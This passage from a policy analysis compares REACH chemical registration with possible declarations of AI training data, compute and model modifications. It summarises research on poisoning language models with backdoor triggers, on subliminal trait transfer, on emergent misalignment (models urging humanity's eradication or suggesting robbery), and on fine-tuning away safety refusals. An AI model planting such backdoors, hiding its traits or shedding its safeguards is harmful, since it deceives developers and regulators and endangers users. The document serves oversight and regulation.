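An attacker can also plant documents in the training data to change how a model behaves, which researchers call data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied how many documents this takes. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They aimed to create a backdoor that would leave the model behaving normally until a particular phrase appeared in its input, and would then make it produce gibberish.

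The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion. The poisoned share was therefore:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

REACH's notification duty for the most hazardous substances in finished articles starts at 0.1 per cent by weight. The poisoned documents' share of the training data was about 1/620 of that threshold. An attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents to reach 0.1 per cent.

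A cut-off by proportion fails here because the harmful amount stays the same while the dataset grows. A cut-off of 0.1 per cent would catch an attack of 420,000 tokens only if the whole dataset contained no more than 420 million tokens. The smallest dataset in the experiment was 14 times that size. In a dataset as large as the one used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the same 250 documents would make up a share about 37,000 times smaller than the cut-off, although Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 would still be enough for an attack at that scale.

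Percentages make more sense for a chair or a telephone than for training data, because the danger from a product depends on how much of the substance escapes and reaches someone, and a material that contains less of it generally releases less. Clean text doesn't dilute a backdoor in this way, probably because it almost never contains the trigger phrase, and so training on it does little to remove the response. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn something.

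Replacing the percentage with a fixed limit of 250 documents would be a mistake, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and others may need more examples. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. When they used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

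*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) complicates this result with fine-tuning experiments on a harmless quirk, answering "Michael" in German. With 100,000 clean examples in the data, the open model Qwen3-8B picked up the quirk from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With no clean examples, even 100,000 poisoned ones produced German answers at most 4 per cent of the time. Adding clean data can therefore make poisoning work better, up to a point. The result also depended on the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters. The quirk did not appear with batches of 64 or fewer. Two developers could therefore declare identical training data and still get different models because they used different batch sizes.

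Proportion does matter for general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Here Δ is the relative increase in a standard measure of prediction error, ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A regulator could reasonably cap the corrupted share at a fixed percentage to guard against shoddy models, but not to guard against sabotage.

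A developer can declare only what it knows about. It would unknowingly register an attacker's documents as part of an ordinary web crawl. A rule that hazardous material must be declared in any amount works well for benzene in petrol, but it wouldn't help with material that somebody else has hidden.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Harmless-looking data can change a model even when nobody has tampered with them. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. For example, they told a "teacher" model to love pandas and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded anything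 that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named pandas more often than a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers.

The effect was stronger for politicians. In one case, the student named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the ordinary student. Inspecting the numbers would probably not have revealed the preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the panda-lover's lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cloud and colleagues had also passed on misaligned behaviour in this way.

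It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. One of the three models that van der Weijden and colleagues tested, Ministral 8B, was almost unaffected. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. When Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student chose the wolf about 50 per cent of the time under the instructions it had trained with, but only 13 per cent of the time without them, close to its starting rate of 9 per cent.

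*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) adds evidence for the effect, reporting that traits were passed on through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, though the transfer was strong for only two of the five traits tested.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) passed a trait from a judge model to a student model through scores alone. The student wrote its own answers, and the judge, which had a hidden preference, graded them. The student never trained on the judge's text. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

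The most informative entry in a declaration of synthetic data is therefore the name of the model that produced or graded it. A description such as "ten thousand lists of numbers" is accurate but useless. The model's name tells a regulator which model to examine, although this helps only if someone has tested that model. REACH similarly identifies substances of unknown or variable composition (UVCBs), such as lavender oil, by their source and manufacturing process.

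### Narrow training, broad effects

A model that learns one kind of bad behavior may start to behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming and advocated eradicating humanity.

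In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect from wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. They fine-tuned one model on bad car maintenance advice and asked it for quick ways to make money. Its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A developer might declare that dataset as "questions and answers, car maintenance", which would give a regulator no reason to examine it further.

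A stricter form could ask whether the answers are correct, but developers often don't know, and correct answers may not rule out the hazard. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but the most upvoted ones still caused some.

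The amount of bad data needed to cause harm varies greatly between experiments. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) identifies 10 to 25 per cent incorrect data as the dangerous range for fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues found that the level varied by subject.

| Experiment | Type of harm | Bad data that had an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Backdoor | 250 documents, or 0.00016 per cent of tokens in the largest model |
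| *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuning | Harmless quirk | About 500 examples among 100,000 clean ones, or 0.5 per cent |
| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuning | Worse performance and safety | 10 per cent |
| Wang and colleagues, health advice | Emergent misalignment | 25 per cent |
| Wang and colleagues, computer code | Emergent misalignment | 75 per cent |

No single cut-off would suit all of these. Diluting the bad data with unrelated conversations doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), this reduced misalignment only slightly, and the choice of bad data had a much larger effect.

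The same data also affect different models differently. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on the same 13 datasets in the same way and measured the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The fine-tuning method reached less of the Qwen model, and the Ministral model lost some general ability, which may explain these extremes. Without those two models, the range is still almost fourfold, from 0.079 to 0.306. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

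This is a problem for any AI version of read-across, because a regulator who saw what a dataset did to one model could not assume that it would do the same to another. Model size doesn't settle the matter, because Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with it, whereas *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that larger models were more susceptible. In that study, only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently, and stopping training earlier on the same data prevented it in most cases.

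Zhang and colleagues came closer to the chemists' method of predicting toxicity from structure. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read a set of test questions, before any harmful fine-tuning. From those recordings they could predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmful its answers to each question would be after the fine-tuning. The method is useful, but it requires access to the model, which a list of datasets can't replace.

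A declaration can also raise a false alarm. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which the misaligned answers almost disappeared. A regulator reading the inputs would see 6,000 insecure examples and about 120 secure ones, and would probably conclude that the model was still misaligned.

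### The risk cup

Chemists have a related problem with combinations. REACH deals with single substances and intentional mixtures, but people and rivers are also exposed to chemicals from many unconnected sources at once. In a policy paper in *Science*, scientists called for a "mixture allocation factor" to cover these coincidental mixtures, according to the European Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026).

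A mixture allocation factor can be explained with a "risk cup", an idea that the US Environmental Protection Agency developed for pesticides. Suppose ten chemicals with similar effects reach the same river, each at 30 per cent of its own safe limit. Each is acceptable alone, but together they fill the cup three times over. The factor would lower the limit for every chemical in advance, because the regulator can't know which others will be present. With a factor of ten, each could reach only a tenth of its limit, and the ten together would just fill the cup. The European Commission does not expect major changes to REACH in the near future.

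The proposal shows that even in chemistry, correctly assessing the hazard of every ingredient can give the wrong answer for the mixture. But it offers AI regulators little practical help, because setting such a factor requires a safe limit for each ingredient and some reason to think that the effects add up. Training data have no known safe limits, and the German-speaking models show that harmless data can strengthen the effect of bad data.

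The closer parallel is with what happens after release, when a customer connects a model without dangerous knowledge to a search engine full of scientific papers. Each may be acceptable alone but not together. The developer can't declare that combination as an input, because the customer creates it.

### When a declaration counts as evidence

Testing the finished product has weaknesses too. Stoykova cites an analysis of 2,366 drugs in which animal tests predicted toxicity in humans barely better than chance. AI tests can miss a backdoor if the tester doesn't happen to use the trigger phrase. Wang and colleagues found that when 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the model still scored zero for misalignment on their behavioural tests, even though an internal feature associated with toxic characters had already become more active. A regulator who knew about the bad data would have had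 a reason to look more closely.

An input declaration is good evidence when the hazard is specialised knowledge that the developer has carefully filtered out of the training data. The regulator can also get it early, because a developer can describe its filter before spending anything on training. The regulator would still want a test to confirm that the filter worked, and the declaration would be weaker evidence if the model could search the web.

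Declarations also help trace problems from one model to another. If someone finds poisoned pages in a public archive or a hidden fault in a widely used teacher model, a registry could show which other models were trained on those pages or on the teacher model's outputs. Finding those models by testing them one at a time would be slow.

In most other cases, a declaration is mainly useful for choosing what to test. A large collection of virology papers in the training data is a reason to test the model's knowledge of virology. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject is a reason to ask the model questions well outside that subject, where emergent misalignment appears.

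Regulators would have to rely mainly on tests of the finished model to judge its honesty, its obedience to harmful requests and other behaviour. Developers would need to test each model, because the same data can leave one model almost unchanged and make another much worse. If a regulator could have only the declaration or the test results, it should choose the test results.

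## Keeping a declaration true as models change

A declaration can be accurate on the day a model goes on sale and wrong a month later, because the developer has trained the model further or a customer has altered it. Chemicals change less often than AI models, but REACH has rules for when factories switch processes or toxicologists discover new hazards.

### How REACH keeps a dossier current

Article 22 of REACH makes registrants responsible for updating their dossiers "without undue delay". Its nine triggers include a change in the substance's composition, a move to another tonnage band, a new use and new knowledge of the risks. Because of that last trigger, a company may have to revise its dossier even if the substance has not changed.

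Many companies were slow to update, so the Commission set deadlines in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1435* (2020):

| What changes | Latest date for the update |
|---|---|
| Composition | 3 months after the company starts making or importing the changed substance |
| Move to a higher tonnage band | 3 months after reaching it, or after the final test reports if the band requires new basic tests |
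| New knowledge of the risks | 6 months after the company learned of it, or should have |
| Safety report or guidance on safe use | 12 months after the company sees that it needs changing |
| Move to a lower tonnage band | No deadline |

A company that needs new basic tests must start negotiating with a laboratory within three months, so it can't use missing data to justify waiting. The Commission set no deadline for reporting a fall in tonnage because the fall may be temporary and an overstated figure endangers nobody. According to a notice reposted by the firm APA Engineering, ECHA and national authorities are now looking for overdue updates, starting with substances that need authorisation.

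A three-month deadline would be too long for AI. A developer that released a new version every two months and always took the full three months to update its file would never have an accurate file on the version currently on sale. An AI rule would need to require the update by the day of release. Developers could meet that deadline more easily than chemical companies could, because a developer already knows what it trained the new version on, whereas a chemical company may have to wait for laboratory results.

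### Passing the news along

Suppliers of hazardous chemicals give their business customers a safety data sheet, which sets out the dangers and precautions. Under Article 31, a supplier must revise the sheet without delay when new information on hazards appears, or when the EU restricts the substance or decides on an authorisation. It must then send the new version to everyone it has supplied in the past 12 months. A customer who discovers a new hazard, or finds that the recommended precautions don't work, must also tell the supplier.

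A customer that wants to use a hazardous substance in a way its supplier's safety information doesn't cover can ask the supplier to add that use. Otherwise, the customer generally has to assess the risks itself and report the use to ECHA. Customers that use less than a tonne of the substance a year don't have to do the assessment, but they still have to report the use.

In practice, the sheets are often long out of date. SDS Manager's *Chemical Industry Takes 20 Months to Update Safety Documents* covers 8,611 cases in which a substance on a safety data sheet was added to the EU's list of substances of very high concern. In 61.6 per cent of cases, the supplier had not revised the sheet since. Where suppliers had revised it, the median delay was 609 days. SDS Manager sells software for managing these sheets, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But even half that delay would be longer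 than many AI models stay on sale.

An AI developer that runs its model on its own computers could do much better than this, since it knows its customers and can warn them all the same day. The 12-month rule would work well for such a developer. It would work badly for one that publishes its model's parameters, because that developer has no list of recipients. The developer can post a notice, and the site that hosts the files may know who downloaded them, but people pass copies on.

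### Research, and models that never leave the company

REACH applies even to a company that makes a substance only for its own use, because the duty to register begins with manufacture. It has two exceptions for research, with very different requirements for the company.

For scientific research, the limit of a tonne a year applies to the whole company, not to each laboratory, as ECHA's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development (SR&D)* (2017) explains. The company must also work under "controlled conditions", which means limiting exposure, for instance by letting only qualified people handle the substance and by collecting the waste. Nobody has to register such small quantities anyway, so the benefit of the exception is that the EU's bans and authorisation rules don't apply either.

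A company can use any quantity of a substance for product and process oriented research, such as a trial run in a pilot plant, without registering it. The company notifies ECHA, lists the customers taking part, and may begin once ECHA confirms that the notification is complete, or after two weeks if it hears nothing to the contrary. According to ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017), the agency can require that only the staff of listed customers handle the substance, that the public never gets it, and that the company collects what is left for disposal. The exemption lasts five years, and ECHA can extend it by up to five more, or up to ten for medicines and for substances that the company doesn't put on the market. After that, the company must register the substance or stop making it and dispose of the remainder.

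Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* draws on these two exceptions for the tests of scale and purpose it applies to AI research. The paper examines whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only in-house. The Act's research exemption, Article 2(6), applies only if science is a model's "sole purpose", so it excludes a general model that staff also use for other work.

A second exemption, Article 2(8), covers research and testing on a model before anyone puts it into service. Pistillo argues that this exemption ends when the developer's own staff start using the model in their work. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its model into its own AI system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. If Pistillo is right, a model that staff in Europe use as a programming assistant would need its technical file from the day they start using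 it, possibly long before its public release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it.

Pistillo presents this as an open question, and there are good arguments on the other side. Few people would describe giving a tool to one's own staff as placing it on the market. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights. A developer could argue that its programming assistant is convenient but not essential, though this becomes less plausible as the assistant does more of the work on the next model. The scale test is also weak. CERN's particle collider is plainly used for scientific research and is one of the largest machines in the world, and EU data protection law describes scientific research without mentioning size.

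REACH's procedure for product research seems a more useful precedent for an input declaration than its definitions. A developer could notify the AI Office that an internal model exists, state which teams use it and under what safeguards, and then have a fixed period to file a full declaration or retire the model. That period should be months rather than the five years REACH allows, which is longer than most models are in use.

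### How models change

Once training stops, a model's parameters stay the same until someone changes them. A declaration that identifies one exact version, using a hash of the parameter file, therefore remains an accurate account of how that version was made. The risk is that people keep relying on the declaration after the model has changed.

The most common change is a new version from the original developer, which may be the old model with a few weeks of extra post-training or an entirely new one under a similar name. Other companies fine-tune models for their own purposes. People also merge models, typically by averaging the parameters of two or more that share a design. Merging uses no new data and almost no compute, so the only inputs to declare are the parent models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the answers of a stronger one. The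 new model's compute figure can be misleadingly low because it excludes the compute used to train the stronger model.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that people who modify somebody else's model can raise its risk by making it more capable or by weakening its safeguards, and may do either by accident. Connecting the model to new tools can also raise the risk, even though it leaves the parameters unchanged. The risk is greater if the original model is very capable or its parameters are public. McKernon and colleagues give the example of BadLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 fine-tuned to remove its safety training.

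### Model families

McKernon and colleagues wanted to avoid a new registration for every small revision. GPT-3 was already eight models when OpenAI published it, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest, and by 2024 the name could refer to at least fifty models. Their solution comes from the FDA, which lets a company register a medicine once if its versions differ only in dose strength.

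Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, a developer would group similar models into a family, give full details only of the most capable version on each measure, and report just the names of the others. A new version would need a full submission if its number of parameters, total training compute or amount of training data exceeded the previous highest by 20 per cent. It would also need one if it did 20 per cent better on a test of a dangerous capability, or passed a set score, such as 80 per cent on a test of whether a model can copy itself and survive without human help. They say that reliable tests of this sort did not exist when they wrote.

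McKernon and colleagues propose that any model released more than two years after its family's first registration should have to start a new family, though elsewhere they give three years as an example of when a full submission falls due. Developers would check every entry twice a year and confirm or correct it. McKernon and colleagues think quarterly reports, which a US proposal called for in September 2024, would be a constant burden for little extra information, while a yearly check would leave entries out of date.

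Developers would be tempted to put all their models into one family. To discourage this, every version in a family would have to meet the same security requirements and have the same open-source status. If one version became powerful enough to trigger a new legal duty, that duty would apply to the whole family. Developers would therefore have a reason to keep a harmless small model apart from their most powerful one.

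This is a sensible way to keep down the paperwork, but the numbers need work. McKernon and colleagues compare a new version with the best one so far, so a developer could add 19 per cent to its compute with each release and never reach the trigger:

1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0

Compute would double in four releases without a full submission. Measuring each version against the last *full* submission would close the gap.

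The two-year limit is also much looser than the 20 per cent rule. The limit exists because better methods make later models more capable for the same compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as in one of the estimates discussed earlier, five weeks of progress have the same effect as 20 per cent more compute, and two years the same effect as 36 times as much. Even at the slowest of those estimates, a little under twofold a year, progress matches a 20 per cent increase in compute in only three and a half months. A family limit of six months or a year would fit the other triggers better.

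### A third of the original compute

The AI Act has a different rule for when a changed model counts as a new one, and it depends on who made the change. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that anything the original provider does after the main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle and never produces a new model. The provider has to keep its technical documentation current, but there is no percentage threshold at which it must start again.

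Anyone who modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties if the change is large enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. These duties cover only the modification, so the new provider's file would describe the data and compute it added, and a regulator would need the original developer's file to make sense of them.

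Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* calls the one-third threshold an "indicative criterion" for the real test of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds that this is a case-by-case judgement. On that reading, a modification that uses little compute but drastically changes the model could count. But the European Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass one third, and that most fine-tuning falls below that threshold. A company that relied on the FAQ would have a fair complaint if the AI Office later took the broader view.

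### One per cent

Suppose a security company downloads an open model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. It fine-tunes the model on attack code with another 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1 per cent of the original compute, which costs about $1.4 million at the prices used earlier. The original model refused nearly all requests to break into computers, but the fine-tuned version refuses none. The success rate on a set of test attacks also rises from 30 to 60 per cent. The company then publishes the fine-tuned version.

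| Rule | Does it require a new filing? |
|---|---|
| Registry: 20 per cent more parameters, compute or data | No. The size is the same and the compute is up by 1 per cent |
| Registry: 20 per cent better on a test of a dangerous capability | Yes, if somebody runs the test |
| Registry: more than two years since the family's first registration | Only if the original is that old |
| AI Act: more than a third of the original compute | No. The company would have had to use 33 times as much |
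| REACH, if a changed model counted as a new substance | Yes |

Under the AI Act, the company would normally have had to document a language model trained from scratch with the same 10²⁴ FLOP, which is ten times the European Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. That model would have been far weaker than the one the company published. California's SB 53 might apply to the company, because the law adds later fine-tuning to the original training run and the total is just above 10²⁶ FLOP. It is less clear whether the law counts another developer's compute toward the total of a company that modifies the model.

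Lowering the AI Act's fraction from a third to a hundredth wouldn't solve the problem. "Emergent Misalignment" used 6,000 fine-tuning examples. If each is 1,000 tokens long and the model in this example has 400 billion active parameters, fine-tuning on them takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs about $20. Any percentage of the original compute low enough to cover that would also cover every hobbyist's fine-tuning.

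REACH requires companies to register a substance they make from another one, regardless of how much work the change took. A factory that buys methanol and oxidises it into formaldehyde, for example, must register the formaldehyde once it makes a tonne a year. Applied strictly to AI, this rule would require a new registration for every fine-tuned model, and Williams and colleagues point out that downstream developers are already numerous and multiplying. But REACH exempts small producers through its one-tonne threshold. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum number of users, which would exempt a model that a dozen people use but might also exempt a dangerous model with few users.

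### Triggers based on behaviour

Of the rules in the table that were made for AI, only one applies to the security company, and it depends on what the model does. Article 22 of REACH offers some support for such a rule, since new knowledge of a substance's risks is enough on its own to require an update.

Under a 20 per cent rule, a developer has to file again if a model's test score rises from 2 to 2.4 per cent, but not if it rises from 80 to 95 per cent, although the model then fails only a quarter as often. Small tests are also noisy. On 200 questions, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent is only about two standard errors. If a developer ran twenty independent tests of that kind on a new version that was no better than the old one, the chance of at least one false alarm would be more than one in three. Setting the threshold in percentage points and requiring a repeat test would solve most of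 these problems.

A capability test would also miss a model that had lost its safeguards but learned nothing new. The trigger therefore has to cover declines, such as a drop in how often the model refuses dangerous requests, as well as gains in capability. The test should include some questions far from the subject of the fine-tuning, because emergent misalignment shows up in the answers to those questions.

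Williams and colleagues list testing for new dangerous capabilities among the duties that regulators could place on downstream developers. Besides the number of developers, they see two difficulties: a small company may not know enough about the original model to test it well, and the original developer can't foresee everything that others will do with it. They would begin with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developers, such as limiting the modifications customers can make. They would regulate downstream developers directly only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

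The work could be divided along the lines of REACH's rules for customers. The original developer would describe the kinds of modification it had tested, such as fine-tuning on a customer's own documents with the safeguards left in place. A company would have to file only if its modification fell outside that description. It would then run a short standard set of tests and send the regulator a notice naming the original model, with a full declaration only if the test results had changed. The security company would have to file, and so would somebody who spent $20 fine-tuning a model on insecure code and offered the result to the public. An anonymous user who strips the safeguards from an open model and shares it on a forum would ignore the rule, so for open models the regulator also needs the original developer to test before release how easily others can remove the safeguards.

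## Whether declarations can be checked

Even an up-to-date declaration is the developer's own account of what it did, and developers have reasons to leave things out. The fifth premise is that someone else can detect a false or careless declaration. ECHA has been checking dossiers since registration began. It has found many poor ones and had some corrected, but it refuses very few.

### What ECHA looks at

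Every dossier goes through a completeness check before ECHA registers the substance. Software confirms that the company has filled in each field required for its tonnage band. Under Article 20 of REACH, this check doesn't assess the quality of the data, so a dossier with a bad study passes as long as the study is there. ECHA's staff also read parts of some dossiers, because software can't distinguish a reasoned case for skipping a test from filler.

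In 2025 ECHA received 13,978 dossiers, including updates, and checked 31 per cent of them by hand as well as by software (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026). It asked for missing information 639 times. It refused 151 registrations, or about 1 per cent, because the company had not completed the file or had not paid the fee. It also invalidated or revoked 206 registrations, though not always as a punishment, since some companies had ceased to exist.

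The compliance check is the stage at which ECHA reads the studies. If it finds data missing or inadequate, it orders the company to supply them by a deadline, and the company can normally keep selling in the meantime. The legal target was to check 5 per cent of dossiers until 2019, when the EU raised it to 20 per cent, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. By the end of 2024 ECHA had checked 15,500 registrations, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*. These were 23 per cent of all registrations, which implies a total of about 67,000, and 34 per cent of registrations for 100 tonnes a year or more.

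One ECHA check can cover several registrations, because companies that register the same substance usually share one set of hazard studies. In 2024, ECHA's 313 checks covered almost 2,000 registrations. ECHA therefore did not read 15,500 dossiers one by one. Counting registrations together is fair for the shared studies, but less convincing for the substance's identity and quantity, which each company reports for itself. Those are the parts of a dossier most like a declaration of training data and compute.

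ECHA concentrates its checks on dossiers that seem likely to have gaps, so they are not a random sample either. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026), a consultancy's summary, reports 1,198 decisions between 2021 and 2025, or about 240 a year, in which ECHA demanded 6,693 pieces of information. ECHA made roughly 300 checks a year in 2023 and 2024, so if those years were typical, around four checks in five ended in a demand for more data. This suggests that ECHA chooses its targets well, but the rate cannot be used to estimate how many of the other dossiers are deficient.

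ECHA cannot fine anyone. Each member state employs its own inspectors and sets its own penalties, and the inspectors check products and warehouses as well as paperwork. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for ministers, describes a joint project in which inspectors carried out 2,603 controls in 29 European countries. One in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, and 16 per cent of the restricted substances they checked did not comply with the rules. Parcels that foreign sellers post directly to consumers make the problem worse because there are too many to open.

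The rule against selling unregistered chemicals fails most visibly at the border, where the importer may have filed nothing. An AI regulator could spot a missing declaration more easily, because a company can hardly sell a large AI model to the public unnoticed, while a chemical can arrive as one ingredient in a tin of imported paint.

### What the German government counted

The best evidence on the quality of the dossiers comes from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which examined them for the country's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. The first study, *REACH Compliance* (Umweltbundesamt, 2015), screened 1,932 dossiers for substances of 1,000 tonnes a year or more. A later study, also titled *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020), covered substances of between 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year.

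Oertel and colleagues reviewed 2,053 dossiers that companies had submitted by March 2017, excluding those from companies that relied on a lead registrant's studies. They checked whether each dossier contained an accepted standard study, or a reason for not supplying one, on each of eight subjects, such as damage to genes, harm to unborn young and toxicity to water life. They then examined the reasons given in 500 randomly selected dossiers.

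| Result, averaged over the eight subjects | Screening of 2,053 dossiers | All checks, random 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 24% | 45% |
| Non-compliant | 8% | 24% |
| No conclusion | 67% | 31% |

The percentages refer to entries, not whole dossiers. An entry is everything a dossier contained on one subject. Entries on aquatic life had the highest non-compliance rate, at 46 per cent. At least 46 per cent of dossiers therefore failed on something, and the share is higher if any dossier passed on aquatic life but failed on another subject.

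An entry was "non-compliant" if the company had neither an acceptable study nor a properly documented substitute for one. More than half of the entries relied on a substitute or a waiver, most often read-across from a similar substance, while only 12 per cent contained a standard test of the substance itself. For most substitutes, Oertel and colleagues checked the paperwork but not the scientific merit. A weak argument could pass if its documents were in order, so ECHA, which also considers the science, might have failed more entries. But a failed entry doesn't mean that the chemical is dangerous. In some cases the company had left out its explanation of why two substances were alike, which may have been sound.

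After three rounds of checks, government toxicologists with access to the full dossiers could not reach a conclusion on 31 per cent of the entries, because doing so required deeper analysis than the project had resources for. For reproductive toxicity, the share was 76 per cent.

These dossiers are now old, and the industry has revised many since. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, started a voluntary programme in 2019, and by the end of 2024 its members had re-examined 5,833 dossiers. *CEFIC has issued its sixth progress report* (Warmington, 2025) states that about 73 per cent of those re-examined in 2024 had received new information or were going to. Some of these updates will be routine, but the figure suggests that companies usually find gaps in their own dossiers when they look for them. EU Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, reports that ECHA's latest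 five-year review found that dossiers had improved but many substances were still waiting for a full evaluation. Measuring the improvement would require another random sample.

An AI regulator could learn from the difference between the German method and ECHA's. Checking suspicious files is the quickest way to find faults, but only a random sample shows how common faults are. Random selection also means that developers can't rely on a tidy-looking file to avoid an audit. A regulator with time for twenty audits a year might reserve five for developers chosen at random.

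### A slogan or a compromise

In *No data, no market* (2023), the environmental law charity ClientEarth considers REACH's central promise, which gives the paper its title, unfulfilled. Citing the European Environment Agency, it says that perhaps 500 of about 26,000 registered substances are well understood. Companies describe the uses of their chemicals too vaguely for anyone to act on, and they update only about 10 per cent of registrations each year.

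ClientEarth argues that this leaves much of the old burden on the authorities, since a government that wants to restrict a chemical must still prove an unacceptable risk. When the EU passed REACH, it expected to adopt 11 restrictions a year. Between January 2011 and March 2022 it adopted 28, or about 2.5 a year. ClientEarth sees dependence on what companies choose to submit as "a structural weakness of any information collection scheme". It wants companies to be required to answer regulators' questions and ECHA to be able to commission its own market studies.

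The French study *No data, no market… really?* describes REACH as a form of joint management, in which regulators and companies systematically compromise and the regulators spend much of their effort teaching. The authorities can't run the system without companies' cooperation, because companies know more about their chemicals and have more money and staff. As a result, the authorities don't strictly apply the rule "no data, no market".

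The two accounts differ more about the remedy than the facts. If ClientEarth is right, tougher duties and penalties would fix most of the trouble, whereas if the French study is right, officials would still have to ask companies to explain their own products. ECHA's figures fit the second account better, because an agency that refuses 1 per cent of dossiers and sends questions about the rest is plainly negotiating. ECHA seems to have had little choice, since applying the rule strictly to the German sample would have taken nearly half of those registrations off the market, in some cases over a missing explanation.

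But compromise works only when companies expect to be worse off if they don't cooperate. Ines Kostić and Marieke Koekkoek, two Dutch members of parliament, interviewed ECHA and others for their *Report on the EU REACH rapporteurship* (2025). They report that ECHA wants more ways to revoke a registration as a last resort, because companies would then supply missing information sooner.

AI developers have an even greater knowledge advantage over their regulators than chemical companies do. Toxicologists outside the chemical industry can repeat a published test on fish, but few people outside the largest AI companies have trained models as large as theirs. An AI regulator should expect to end up in the same kind of partnership, and it would be better off having, from the start, the power to suspend a registration.

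### The revision that stalled

The European Commission planned to strengthen the checks but dropped the plan. In October 2020 it announced a revision of REACH meant, among other things, to improve the quality of dossiers and the control of imports. It postponed the proposal several times, and in September 2025 its quality-control panel, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a draft. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, as National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports.

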